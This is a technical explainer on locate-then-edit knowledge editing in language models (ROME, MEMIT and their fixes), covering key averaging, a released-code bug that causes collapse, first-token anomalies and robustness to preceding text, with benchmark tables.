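The loss seems small in some models. Gupta and colleagues made single edits for 1,000 CounterFact facts, using a stabilized variant of ROME and restricting both methods to one layer. Under the comparison rule, generalization was 97.3% for ROME and 97.1% for MEMIT in GPT-J, and 96.7% and 91.7% in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the average margin between the new and old objects' probabilities on paraphrases was also smaller for MEMIT, at 58 percentage points compared with 69 for ROME, which is expected if the keys retrieved less of the change.

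When both methods spread their edits over several layers, the gap in Llama-2-7B nearly disappeared (98.1% and 98.0%). One likely reason is that later layers compensate for shortfalls at earlier ones, leaving only the last layer's shortfall.

Gupta and colleagues built EMMET, a version of ROME for batches of edits that makes every edited key retrieve its new value exactly. It scored about the same as MEMIT. They reason that the key is itself an approximation, averaged over several contexts, so fitting it exactly gains little. In the MEMIT paper, however, Meng and colleagues attributed ROME's better generalization on small numbers of edits to its requirement that the key retrieve the new value exactly. The single-layer results suggest that the requirement matters little in GPT-J and somewhat more in Llama-2-7B.

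When a batch edits several facts, a query can also retrieve changes meant for other subjects. For example, "Republic of Slovenia" might retrieve a quarter of Slovenia's change and a little of Croatia's if the same batch edited both. The edited subjects can be identified from the update, because multiplying $\Delta$ by the covariance matrix leaves rows that are combinations of the edited keys. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* to pick out over 99% of the subjects edited in Llama3-8B-Instruct from a list of candidates.

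### Spreading the change over layers

MEMIT applies this update at each edited layer in turn, so a differently worded query has a separate retrieved fraction at each one. If the layers supply equal shares and the edit at one layer doesn't alter the keys at the next, the query receives roughly the average of these fractions. If "Republic of Slovenia" had a fraction of 0.25 at each of GPT-J's six edited layers, it would receive 0.25, the same as from an edit at any one of them. If its fraction rose in even steps from 0.1 at the first layer to 0.7 at the last, it would receive 0.4, whereas an edit at only the first layer would give 0.1 and an edit at only the last would give 0.7. Spreading the edit makes the result depend less on the choice of layer, but it doesn't make the keys more similar.

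The shares may not be equally useful, however, because a vector computed for the last edited layer may have a different effect at an earlier one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested this on 200 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They added each layer's share directly to the MLP's output, so that mismatched keys could not affect the result, and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The rise was close to 1, the maximum, at the last edited layer, but below 0.7 at the other layers and below 0.1 at the first. Changes computed separately for each layer produced a rise close to 1 at every layer.

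This comparison counts less against MEMIT than it seems to, because the shares differ in size as well as in distance from the last layer. In GPT-J the first layer's share is a sixth of the full vector, while the last layer's is the full vector. In the worked example, too, a sixth of the change would leave "Europe" well ahead. MEMIT relies on all the edited layers together, and Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers in GPT-J improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Size is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the vectors that Li and colleagues computed for the earlier layers also differed in direction from MEMIT's, and the difference grew with distance from the last layer.

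Li and colleagues propose editing only the first and last layers of the range and computing a change for each. This improved MEMIT and three related methods by an average of 36% in tests with long sequences of edits. Those tests mostly concern damage that builds up over many edits, so they don't show that the method would help a single edit reach an alias.

### A floor for aliases and a ceiling for other subjects

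Yan and colleagues derive two bounds on whitened similarity from the requirement that an edit should reach other wordings but not other subjects. They start with how much the edit must change the logits. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the logit lead of "Europe" over "Antarctica" before the edit, and $\epsilon_2$ the lead that "Antarctica" should have afterwards. The inserted value has to shift the difference between the two logits by more than $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$. A lead of about 2.2 gives "Antarctica" 90% of the probability if "Europe" is its only competitor, and reaching 90% against more competitors requires a larger lead.

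A different wording of the subject retrieves the value only in proportion to its similarity with the edited key. Yan and colleagues conclude that every equivalent key $k_s$ must satisfy

$$k_s^T C^{-1} k_* \;\geq\; \beta_{\min} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\lVert (w_{t_*} - w_t)^T W_V \rVert \cdot \lVert v_* \rVert}$$

Here $w_{t_*}$ and $w_t$ are the vectors with which the model scores "Antarctica" and "Europe" at the output, and $W_V$ is the matrix through which attention copies information from the subject to the end of the prompt. For an unrelated key $k_o$, whose own correct answer leads "Antarctica" by $\epsilon_3$, the similarity must stay below a ceiling:

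$$\lvert k_o^T C^{-1} k_* \rvert \;\leq\; \beta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \lVert w - w_{t_*} \rVert \cdot \lVert W_V \rVert \cdot \lVert v_* \rVert}$$

These formulas use the raw similarity, but ROME's update divides it by the edited key's similarity with itself. Yan and colleagues divide the same way when they measure keys, so each measurement is the fraction of the edit that a key retrieves.

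In the worked example, the floor is $4/10 = 0.4$ for "Antarctica" to win at all and 0.62 for it to lead by 2.2. An unrelated subject for which "Europe" leads by 4 has a ceiling of 0.4. The alias, at 0.25, is below the floor, and the unrelated key, at 0.75, is above the ceiling.

A larger value would make the edit reach the alias. If the full change were worth 20 logits instead of 10, a fraction of 0.25 would put "Antarctica" ahead by 1. But the length of $v_*$ is in the denominator of both bounds, so a larger value lowers the ceiling as well as the floor, and "Antarctica" would now lead by 11 for the unrelated subject. No choice of length can fix an edit when an unrelated key is more similar to the edited key than an alias is, at least if both start from the same lead. ROME tends to write large values, and in Llama-2-7B, Yan and colleagues found that they were considerably longer than the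 vectors they replaced. MEMIT's limit on $\delta$ restrains this but raises the floor.

Both bounds use the largest effect that a vector of the value's length could have, rather than the value's actual effect. Within the simplified model, an alias below the floor must therefore fail, because even a value in the best direction would be too weak. An alias above the floor may still fail. An unrelated key below the ceiling is safe, and one above it may also be unharmed if the inserted value happens to have little effect on its answer. Finding many unrelated keys above the ceiling would therefore show a risk of damage, but confirming actual damage would require testing the model's answers.

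The simplified model has a single path from the edited layer to the output, through one attention layer. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the real signal passes through further layers and may go through attention several times, but they argue that the direct path is the most immediate and deserves particular attention. The model omits, among other things, the later MLPs, which can add their own information about Slovenia. If they still respond to the country and add "Europe", the edit needs a larger fraction than the floor. They could also respond to the inserted vector and strengthen "Antarctica", so that a smaller fraction would be enough.

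The derivation also assumes that attention gives the end of the name as much weight as possible. With "Republic of Slovenia", the model might take part of its answer from "Republic", where the edit has written little or nothing. A low retrieved fraction, such as the values below 0.4 that Yan and colleagues measured for most rephrased names, is thus good evidence that an alias receives little of the edit. The fraction at which the answer changes depends on the rest of the network and may differ between aliases.

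## Using the same kind of key when editing and when querying

The formula for ROME's update contains the averaged key $k_*$ four times. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code Meng and colleagues released has the bare key in two of those places. With $k_o$ for the bare key, the two versions are

$$\Delta_{paper} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad \Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

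The file *compute u* computes the row vector $k_*^T C^{-1}$, using keys averaged over the prefixes. A second file, *compute v*, computes the rest. After searching for the value, it runs the original prompt once more without a prefix and takes both the current output $Wk_o$ and the denominator from that run.

In the paper's version, the denominator is the whitened similarity of a key with itself, which is always positive. In the code, it is the similarity of two different keys, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The closer it is to zero, the larger the change to the weights.

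The retrieved fraction makes the consequences easier to see. Multiplying the code's update by any key $k$ gives

$$f_{code}(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_o} = \frac{f(k)}{f(k_o)}$$

where $f$ is the fraction under the paper's formula. The bare key always retrieves exactly 1, so the edit looks fine on the original prompt. Every other key's fraction grows by a factor of $1/f(k_o)$. If the bare key is close to the average, with $f(k_o) = 0.9$, the other fractions rise by about a tenth and nobody would notice.

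Take the earlier two-coordinate example, with $k_* = (2, 1)$, and suppose the bare key is $(2, -0.9)$. Then $f(k_o) = 0.05$, and the code multiplies every fraction by 20. The averaged key retrieves 20 times the intended change, and the unrelated subject, whose fraction was 0.75, retrieves 15 times the intended change.

### How one edit can wreck a model

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that, during long sequences of ROME edits, inserting certain single facts suddenly made the model useless for other tasks. The paper calls these disabling edits. They also ruined a fresh model, and they moved the weights about a thousand times as far as other edits did. ROME still inserted the facts successfully, as one would expect if the bare key always retrieves the full change. The paper concluded that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of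 ROME, but Gupta and colleagues later traced them to the mixed keys in the code.

Yang, Sun and colleagues independently reported the same mismatch in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024). Making one edit at a time, they compared facts whose edits made a model collapse with 1,000 ordinary facts from CounterFact. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. A perplexity of 69 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 69 equally likely tokens.

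| Model | Average denominator, normal cases | Average denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Highest perplexity after a collapse-case edit | The same with averaged keys throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 26,000 is about as bad as guessing at random among half of them. In GPT-2 XL, the denominators were 240 times smaller in collapse cases than in normal ones, while the numerators were only about twice as large, so the numerators can't account for the collapse.

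A rough calculation suggests why the damage reaches every kind of text. If the averaged keys in the collapse cases have about the same whitened length as in normal cases, the bare key's fraction $f(k_o)$ is roughly 0.04/9.60, or 1/240, and the code multiplies all other fractions by 240. An ordinary key in GPT-2 XL, which should retrieve about 1/80 of the change, would then retrieve about three times the whole change. This would happen at nearly every token. In the typical example from Gupta and colleagues, the model repeats one word.

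Using the same kind of key throughout prevents the sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues tested the averaged key everywhere (r-ROME) and the bare key everywhere (p-ROME), making 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. Efficacy under the comparison rule was 62.4% with the released code, 97.9% with r-ROME and 99.9% with p-ROME. Since both consistent versions work, the collapse comes from mixing the keys. The two versions do differ on paraphrases, and neither makes long sequences of edits safe, because the edits still badly damage neighbouring facts, though more gradually. Specificity was 59.5% for r-ROME and 52.6% for p-ROME, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

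### Why the first token is different

In almost all the collapse cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. An edit to a fact about "Slovenia", which is two tokens, would probably not have caused a collapse. An edit to "France belongs to the continent of" could have caused one if the tokenizer encoded "France" as a single token.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. In every layer, the attention module gives it a transformed copy of its own vector. When the same name follows a ten-token prefix, it also receives a mixture of information from the prefix tokens. By the layer that ROME edits, the name's vectors in these two positions can be very far apart.

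Yang and colleagues tested whether the keys were abnormal because of their position at the start of the prompt or because of these particular subjects. They projected the keys into two dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, the keys for the first tokens of prompts that ROME edits safely also fell far from other tokens' keys. When the researchers put random text in front of the collapse prompts, those subjects' keys fell among the normal ones. Both results suggest that the position causes the anomaly.

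First-token keys are also very similar to each other. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, their average distance from their common centre was 0.578, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. An edit that places France in Antarctica using only its bare first-token key might therefore place Canada there too, because "Canada" at the start of a prompt might have nearly the same key. However, whitening can magnify small differences between keys, so the distances alone don't show how much the edit would affect other subjects.

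The first token's inability to attend to other tokens may not fully explain the anomaly. Yang and colleagues found support for this explanation in the encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can attend to later ones and the anomaly does not appear. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, and position embeddings also matter in at least some models. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding reduced GPT-2 XL's average perplexity after collapse-case edits from 19,878 to 1,398, which is still far above normal. The same change did not help GPT-J or Llama-2-7B. Yang and colleagues leave the underlying cause open.

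Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse after edits to the same facts whose edits made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse. Their tokenizers put a special start-of-text token before every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, all three models collapsed. The first-token keys in these three models don't cluster as they do in GPT-2 XL, so clustering isn't necessary for collapse.

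The start token doesn't prevent every collapse in Llama-2-7B. In CounterFact, 21 edits still collapse the model, all with subjects that end in a full stop. The same edits don't collapse the other four models. The denominator is also tiny when Llama-2-7B collapses, and consistent keys prevent the collapse, but nobody has explained why a full stop should separate the bare key from the averaged one.

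### An edit that works only after other text

Yang and colleagues' corrected version, C-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as r-ROME does. The original prompt is therefore no longer guaranteed to retrieve the full change, because a query with the bare key now retrieves $f(k_o)$.

For most facts, r-ROME is only slightly less effective than the released code. In single edits to GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues measured an efficacy of 99.9% with the released code and 99.0% with r-ROME. The average margin between the new and old objects' probabilities fell from 97.9 to 93.4 percentage points.

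For first-token subjects, $f(k_o)$ is close to zero, so the edit has almost no effect. On the GPT-2 XL collapse cases, C-ROME's efficacy was 5.19%, or 4 of 77. The model did not collapse, but it mostly failed to give the new answer on the very prompt used for the edit. Yang and colleagues then put a random prefix, one of those used in computing the key, before each query. Efficacy rose to 100% in GPT-2 XL, from 30.6% to 100% in GPT-J, and from 18.7% to 91.3% in Llama-2-7B.

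This is the cleanest demonstration that an edit can depend on the text before the name. The fact, the edited weights, the spelling of the name and the wording of the question all stay the same. The prefix has nothing to do with the subject, so it can't be supplying the answer. An alias or a paraphrase usually changes several things at once, and its failure might mean that the edit was weak to begin with. Here, the same weights produce the new answer as soon as some other text comes first. (In GPT-2 the prefix also puts a space before the name, which can change its token, so position may not be the only difference.)

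The result shows that an edit's success can depend almost entirely on using the same kind of key when editing and when querying, but it comes from an extreme case. The 77 facts are about one in 285 CounterFact records. The test prefixes also came from the editing procedure, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how well the edit would work after unfamiliar text.

Generalization also remained poor, rising only from 14.3% to 16.9% on the GPT-2 XL collapse cases, compared with 41.9% on normal cases. CounterFact's paraphrases usually have text before the name already, so moving the name away from the start could not help much, and these edits must fail on paraphrases for some other reason.

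Adding a prefix to every query is an awkward remedy outside a benchmark. Another option is to give the bare key more weight in the average. MEMIT's released code gives it half the weight, so MEMIT should do better than C-ROME when a one-token name comes first, but Yang and colleagues tested only ROME. MEMIT should also avoid the vanishing denominator, because for a single fact its formula divides by $1 + s$, which can't be less than 1.

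### Checking the code and the edit

The retrieved fraction, $f(k_o)$, can indicate both problems. The file *compute v* prints the denominator as "Division Factor". Because *compute u* scales the row vector to length one, this denominator has to be divided by the product of the row vector and the averaged key to give $f(k_o)$. A value near 1 means that the bare and averaged keys agree well enough. If it is near zero, the mixed-key code will make a very large update, while the consistent code will make an edit that fails on the original prompt.

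The input should also start the same way in editing and querying. If the model normally receives a start-of-text token, the key should come from text that has one. Chat templates put markers, and often a system prompt, before the user's words, so a name that opens the user's question is never the first token. A key computed without the template therefore comes from a context that doesn't occur when the model is deployed. Yang and colleagues didn't test chat templates, but the same reasoning applies.

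Tests should include the name both at the start of the input and later on. For the Slovenia edit, that means trying "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" alone and after a sentence that played no part in computing the key. Some of these sentences should be about related topics, because words closely related to the original fact tend to receive a lot of attention and can bring back the old answer. For Slovenia, a sentence about the European Union would be a harder test than one about the weather. *Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced CHED, a benchmark that puts such sentences before the edit prompt, for example a question about who develops the iPhone before "Tim Cook, who works for". Tests should also measure perplexity on unrelated text after each edit, since a disabling edit can pass the efficacy test.

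Toolkits don't all apply the correction by default. zjunlp's *EasyEdit*, a popular collection of editing methods, still mixed the two keys in a public copy from about May 2024. In a request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers to adopt the corrected code. They added it as a separate method, and EasyEdit's documentation still listed both ROME and r-ROME as of July 2026. It also mentions a November 2024 fix for "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT but doesn't describe the bugs, so choosing r-ROME is safer than assuming that the option called ROME is now correct.

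According to the catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *kmeng01/rome*, the original ROME repository was last updated in April 2024, a month after *Rebuilding ROME* appeared, and its README doesn't mention the mismatch. The README for the corrected code, scalable-model-editing's *Rebuilding ROME*, explains the error but writes the faulty denominator with the bare key on both sides. That product would always be positive, so it could not cause the collapse through a vanishing denominator. The error to look for when checking an implementation is the one in the paper and in *compute v*, which has the averaged key on one side and the bare key on the other.

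## Whether averaging keys over prefixes helps

An implementation that uses one kind of key throughout can use either the bare key or the averaged key. ROME averages the key over several prefixes because the text before a name changes the key, and the average should be closer than the bare key to the keys that later prompts produce.

When the averaged key is used throughout, the update formula guarantees only that the retrieved fraction has a mean of exactly 1 over the contexts in the average. This guarantee doesn't cover other prompts, which are the ones users write.

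### What averaging removes from a key

A made-up model of the key shows what to expect. Suppose that the key for "Slovenia" is always the sum of a stable part $m$, which belongs to the name, and a noise part $n_j$, which depends on the text before it:

$$k_j = m + n_j$$

Suppose also that, after whitening, $m$ has a squared length of 6 and each $n_j$ a squared length of 4, and that the noise parts are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. (Unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are usually close to perpendicular.) Averaging $N$ keys leaves $m$ as it is, but most of the noise cancels, and its squared length falls to $4/N$. A fresh context brings noise of its own, which matches nothing in the average. Only the stable part counts towards its retrieved fraction:

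$$f_{new} = \frac{6}{6 + 4/N}$$

An alias has a different stable part. If the stable parts of "Republic of Slovenia" and "Slovenia" have a whitened similarity of 1.8, the alias retrieves $1.8/(6 + 4/N)$.

| Prefixes averaged | A context in the average | A fresh context | The alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

With one prefix, the edit stores the noise of that context along with the name, so the same name after other text retrieves only 0.60 of the change. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models trained on long passages often can't recall a fact unless the text that preceded it in training also precedes the question.

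Most of the gain comes from the first ten prefixes. Going from one to ten adds 0.34 to the fraction for a fresh context, and going from ten to fifty adds only 0.05. The alias can never get above $1.8/6 = 0.3$, because averaging removes only noise and the alias's key differs in its stable part. If "Antarctica" needed a fraction of 0.4 to overtake "Europe", as in the earlier example, the edit would fail for "Republic of Slovenia" with any number of prefixes. Averaging could make the edit work for an alias only if the alias's threshold lay between 0.18 and 0.3.

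The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the released programs. The file *rome main* generates 21 equally weighted texts for ROME, which would give a fresh context 0.97. MEMIT's unequal weights leave noise of $4 \times (0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2) = 1.2$, so a fresh context gets 0.83 and the original prompt 1.11, before the shrinkage that MEMIT applies to both. In this model, MEMIT's average removes about as much noise as averaging three equally weighted texts would.

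Real noise may cancel less completely, because ROME's prefixes are all short openings of sentences and may all push the key in a direction that a long article doesn't. Suppose 1 of the 4 units of noise is common to all short openings. With 50 prefixes, a new short opening would retrieve 0.99 of the change but a long article only 0.85, and adding more short openings could never raise the long article's figure above 0.86. In that case, using more varied prefixes would help more than adding more of the same kind.

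Averaging could also make an edit leak slightly more to unrelated subjects. In the example, the mean squared fraction of the edit that ordinary keys retrieve rises from 1/10 with one prefix to about 1/6 with fifty, because the averaged key is shorter.

### Averaged keys against bare keys

Gupta and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they corrected ROME's mixed keys. They made 5,000 single edits from CounterFact with r-ROME, which uses the averaged key, and with p-ROME, which uses the bare key. Scores are percentages under the comparison rule. The margin is how much more probable the new object is than the old one on paraphrases, averaged and given in percentage points.

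| Model | Key | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Margin on paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Averaged | 98.98 | 95.75 | 59.65 | 76.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | Bare | 99.68 | 88.67 | 46.60 | 76.28 |
| GPT-J | Averaged | 99.74 | 99.09 | 70.86 | 80.62 |
| GPT-J | Bare | 99.90 | 97.04 | 63.01 | 80.00 |

Averaging keys over prefixes cut the failure rate on paraphrases from 11.3% to 4.3% in GPT-2 XL and from 3.0% to 0.9% in GPT-J. The bare key, computed without prefixes, did slightly better on the original prompt, as expected, because that prompt then retrieves exactly the full change. Specificity was about the same, so there is no sign that averaging causes extra leakage.

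The abnormal keys of one-token names at the start of a prompt affect only about one CounterFact record in 285, so they can't explain much of the seven-point gap.

The test favors averaging, though, because the unrelated sentences in CounterFact's paraphrases resemble ROME's prefixes. The samples that Gupta and colleagues print include "Therefore, I like." and "On this day." The comparison is good evidence that averaging helps an edit hold after text of this kind, but it doesn't show that averaging helps with a long document, a question about Europe or an alias.

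Because both versions are fixed, the experiment also doesn't show whether five prefixes would have worked as well as twenty, or whether longer or more varied ones would have worked better.

The results for long sequences of edits are less clear. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, r-ROME still scored higher than p-ROME on paraphrases (96.2% against 94.1%), but towards the end of the sequence p-ROME preserved more of the model's ability on other tasks. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the random prefixes add instability. In GPT-2 XL, however, p-ROME did worse on those other tasks.

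### After long unrelated text

Yan and colleagues edited one fact at a time and tested each edit with and without 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt. An edit succeeded only if the new object ranked first. Each cell below gives the success rate without the text and then with it. The rates with text come from half of the test passages, and the other half gave rates within two points.

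| Model | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 89.8 | 99.3 → 92.3 | 92.1 → 68.2 | 88.5 → 72.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.9 → 94.6 | 99.7 → 95.0 | 97.2 → 77.2 | 94.1 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 99.6 → 94.1 | 99.6 → 97.6 | 98.3 → 76.8 | 95.4 → 88.8 |

On CounterFact, ROME loses 5 to 10 points, a fairly small loss for text fifty times as long as the longest standard prefix. Correcting the mixed keys makes no difference here, since r-ROME scored 89.5% on Llama-2-7B.

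Keys change a good deal when long text precedes the subject. In Llama-2-7B, such text reduced the normalized whitened similarity to the original key from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. The made-up model's similarity of 0.60 for a single prefix is within that range. However, a two-dimensional plot of the keys for "Slovenia" shows only a slight shift after long text. If the similarities are typical, many edits must succeed with much less than the full change, which is plausible because ROME writes large values.

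MEMIT lost less than ROME in every case. If the implementation weighted the keys as the released code does, MEMIT should lose more under the made-up model, because its average contains more noise. Spreading the edit over several layers may compensate for this. The quality of the average doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two methods.

The larger losses on zsRE may not come from the key alone. Its prompts are questions, and a model can begin a correct answer in many ways. *SUIT* counted "the" 4,902 times among the first tokens of Llama 3's answers to zsRE questions. A long passage could make such an opening more likely, and the edit would then count as a failure even if the model then gave the new object.

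Yan and colleagues didn't test p-ROME, so it is unclear how much of the robustness on CounterFact comes from averaging.

### After unrelated text, in a batch of edits

Text before the prompt does more damage when MEMIT edits many facts at once. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edited 200 CounterFact facts together and varied the length of that text.

| Tokens before the prompt | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
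|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.50% | 99.50% |
| 5 | 84.15% | 90.35% |
| 10 | 80.35% | 84.25% |
| 50 | 77.40% | 85.10% |

Putting five tokens before the prompt lowers accuracy by 14 points in Llama-2-7B, and another 45 tokens lower it by only 7 more. This is roughly what one would expect from an average that gives the bare key half the weight, because it favors the original prompt only when nothing comes before it. In a separate run with longer text, accuracy in Llama-2-7B fell from 84.75% after 5 tokens to 66.50% after 200, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points over the same range.

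Yan and colleagues found that single MEMIT edits in Llama-2-7B lost only 7 points, even after 512 tokens. The two studies used different facts and text, but the gap between their results suggests that something about the batch adds to the loss.

Dai and colleagues blame interference between the edited facts. Text before the name can make a prompt about Slovenia retrieve more of the changes meant for other subjects. If the edit moves Slovenia to Antarctica and Croatia, which has a similar key, to Asia, retrieving part of Croatia's change pulls the answer for Slovenia towards Asia. This does little harm when the edit moves both countries to Antarctica.

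To measure this, they compared how similar each fact's key was to the other keys with how similar its required change was to the other changes, using cosine similarity for both. A large divergence between the two sets of similarities means that facts with similar keys need different changes. When 50 tokens of text came before the prompt in Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 90% for the ten facts with the smallest divergence and 45% for the ten with the largest. Only three of the 200 edits failed without any added text, so accuracy for the ten facts with the largest divergence must have been at least 70% before the text was added, and the text lowered it by at least 25 percentage points.

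EAMET does not change the keys. While searching for each fact's change, it adds penalties that make the similarities between changes follow the similarities between keys. With this method, accuracy dropped by at most 7% after 200 tokens in the three models tested. So, at least for batches of edits, adjusting how the values are computed can recover part of the accuracy loss that seems to come from averaging keys.

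### After text about the old answer

Text on a related topic can bring back the old answer as well as shift the key. In the CHED benchmark from *Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, each added sentence has at most 20 words and contains the subject, the old object, the new object, or a word that the database Wikidata links to one of them. For an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, one sentence mentions basketball and another mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation.

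The researchers made 1,000 edits with each method. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new object and not the old one. PMET and JEEP are later locate-then-edit methods, and CoRE is the remedy the paper proposes. Each column gives the success rate for a different word in the added sentence.

| Model | Method | No sentence | Subject | Old object | Word linked to subject | Word linked to old object |
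|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 90.9 | 86.4 | 46.4 | 82.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | PMET | 79.1 | 67.8 | 36.0 | 65.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | JEEP | 73.5 | 67.9 | 35.9 | 65.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CoRE | 92.4 | 89.0 | 55.4 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 86.5 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 78.0 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B | PMET | 81.6 | 67.6 | 41.5 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B | JEEP | 73.7 | 48.7 | 21.2 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
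| Mistral-7B | CoRE | 88.3 | 83.5 | 63.0 | 83.8 | 79.8 |

Mentioning the old object lowers the success rate by far the most. One mention halves MEMIT's success rate in Llama-3-8B, and even a word linked to the old object lowers it by 18 points. EMMET did better in that model, with 78.0% success after the old object, but only because its edits had largely destroyed the model, whose average score on general tasks fell from 49.9 to 7.4. The paper doesn't test ROME.

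The content of the sentence matters more than its form. A word linked to the old object lowered MEMIT's success about as much on its own (73.2%) as in a full sentence (72.7%). The most frequent linked words, such as "English", did little harm, and MEMIT still succeeded 88.0% of the time when the sentences used them.

Some of the measured loss comes from the strict scoring. After an edit that moved Melilla from Africa to Europe, the model answered "Europe" but then described Melilla as the northernmost city in Africa, which counts as a failure. In another test on Llama-3-8B, the researchers scored only the first 10 tokens, and MEMIT's success after a word linked to the old object was 86.5%, compared with 72.7% for the longer text. If the edits were otherwise the same, about half of the failures in the longer text came from what the model wrote after the first 10 tokens.

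The opposite error affects prompts that contain the new object. The unedited Llama-3-8B is scored as successful on 40.1% of them, presumably because it repeats the object from the prompt.

*SUIT* also reports CHED results for Llama 3, with much smaller losses. MEMIT scored 73.6% when the prompt followed a sentence containing the old object and 74.5% on average across all kinds of preceding sentence, compared with 76.2% on CounterFact with no preceding sentence. The setup differs, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. MEMIT also started from a lower score in these tests, and the edits that worked may have been the more robust ones.

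### Separating the two causes

The 10-token test also included random sentences, so it can roughly separate the effect of a changed key from the effect of the added sentence's content. MEMIT succeeded 92.4% of the time after random sentences and 86.5% after sentences linked to the old object. Both kinds of sentence change the key, so the difference of about 6 points is probably due mostly to content.

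The gap widened when the researchers put the same sentences into a user's chat message. Success fell to 87.4% after random sentences and to 73.9% after sentences linked to the old object. They suggest that chat models pay particular attention to what users write, which could explain the second figure. But the 5-point drop after random sentences also fits the simpler explanation that MEMIT normally computes its keys without the chat template.

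Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for the two effects inside the model. They put the old answer before the prompt as a Wikipedia summary of it, a repetition of it, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They then ran the edited model on the plain prompt, but replaced the vector at one token and one layer with the vector from the run that included the added text.

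Replacing the vector at the last subject token in the early layers made the new answer less likely but did not put the old answer ahead. The old answer also ranked below the new one at that token throughout the early layers. The added text therefore weakened the new fact at that token without restoring the old one. A lower retrieved fraction would have the same effect, but Xie and colleagues didn't measure the fraction, and the vector they replaced contains more than the key.

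Replacing the vector at the end of the prompt in later layers did make the old answer more likely than the new one. Xie and colleagues traced this to particular attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, which bring information about the old answer to the last token. When they set the output of these heads to zero in Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads are only part of the cause.

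A better key can't do much about this second route. Even if "ia" retrieves the full change, the model can still get "Europe" from the words before the name or from layers the edit didn't change. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that the original facts remain encoded after editing. A sparse mask on the weights, trained on a small set of edits, restored original answers for other edited facts too.

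r-ROME's behaviour fits this account. Llama-3-8B edited with either ROME or r-ROME returned to the old answer in 55.0% of cases after the Wikipedia summary. After the repetition, it did so in 61.7% of cases with ROME and 64.4% with r-ROME. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which earlier edits had failed, so these figures don't measure how often edits fail in general.

A more direct test would be to run the edited model on a failing prompt and replace the actual key at "ia" with the averaged one. If the model then answered "Antarctica", the actual key caused the failure. If it still answered "Europe", the old answer came from something other than the key, and no way of averaging would have helped.

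### Whether better prefixes make a better average

CoRE, the remedy in the CHED paper, changes MEMIT in two ways. The first change replaces the generic openings with 15 sentences for each edit, five containing the subject, five the old object and five the new one. For the Slovenia edit, some of these sentences would mention Europe. In Llama-3-8B, such prefixes produced more varied outputs at the edited token than MEMIT's openings did. A layer's output can vary only if its key does, so this supports the suspicion that short generic openings cover a narrow range of contexts.

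The second change concerns the search for the value. Even when the same trial vector replaces the output after every prefix, the later layers still process it differently, and the researchers found that MEMIT edits increase these differences. CoRE adds a penalty on them:

$$L_{prefix} = \frac{\mu}{LD}\sum_{l}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^l - h_j^l \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ after prefix $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, $D$ is the length of each state, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search favours a value that has much the same effect whatever the prefix.

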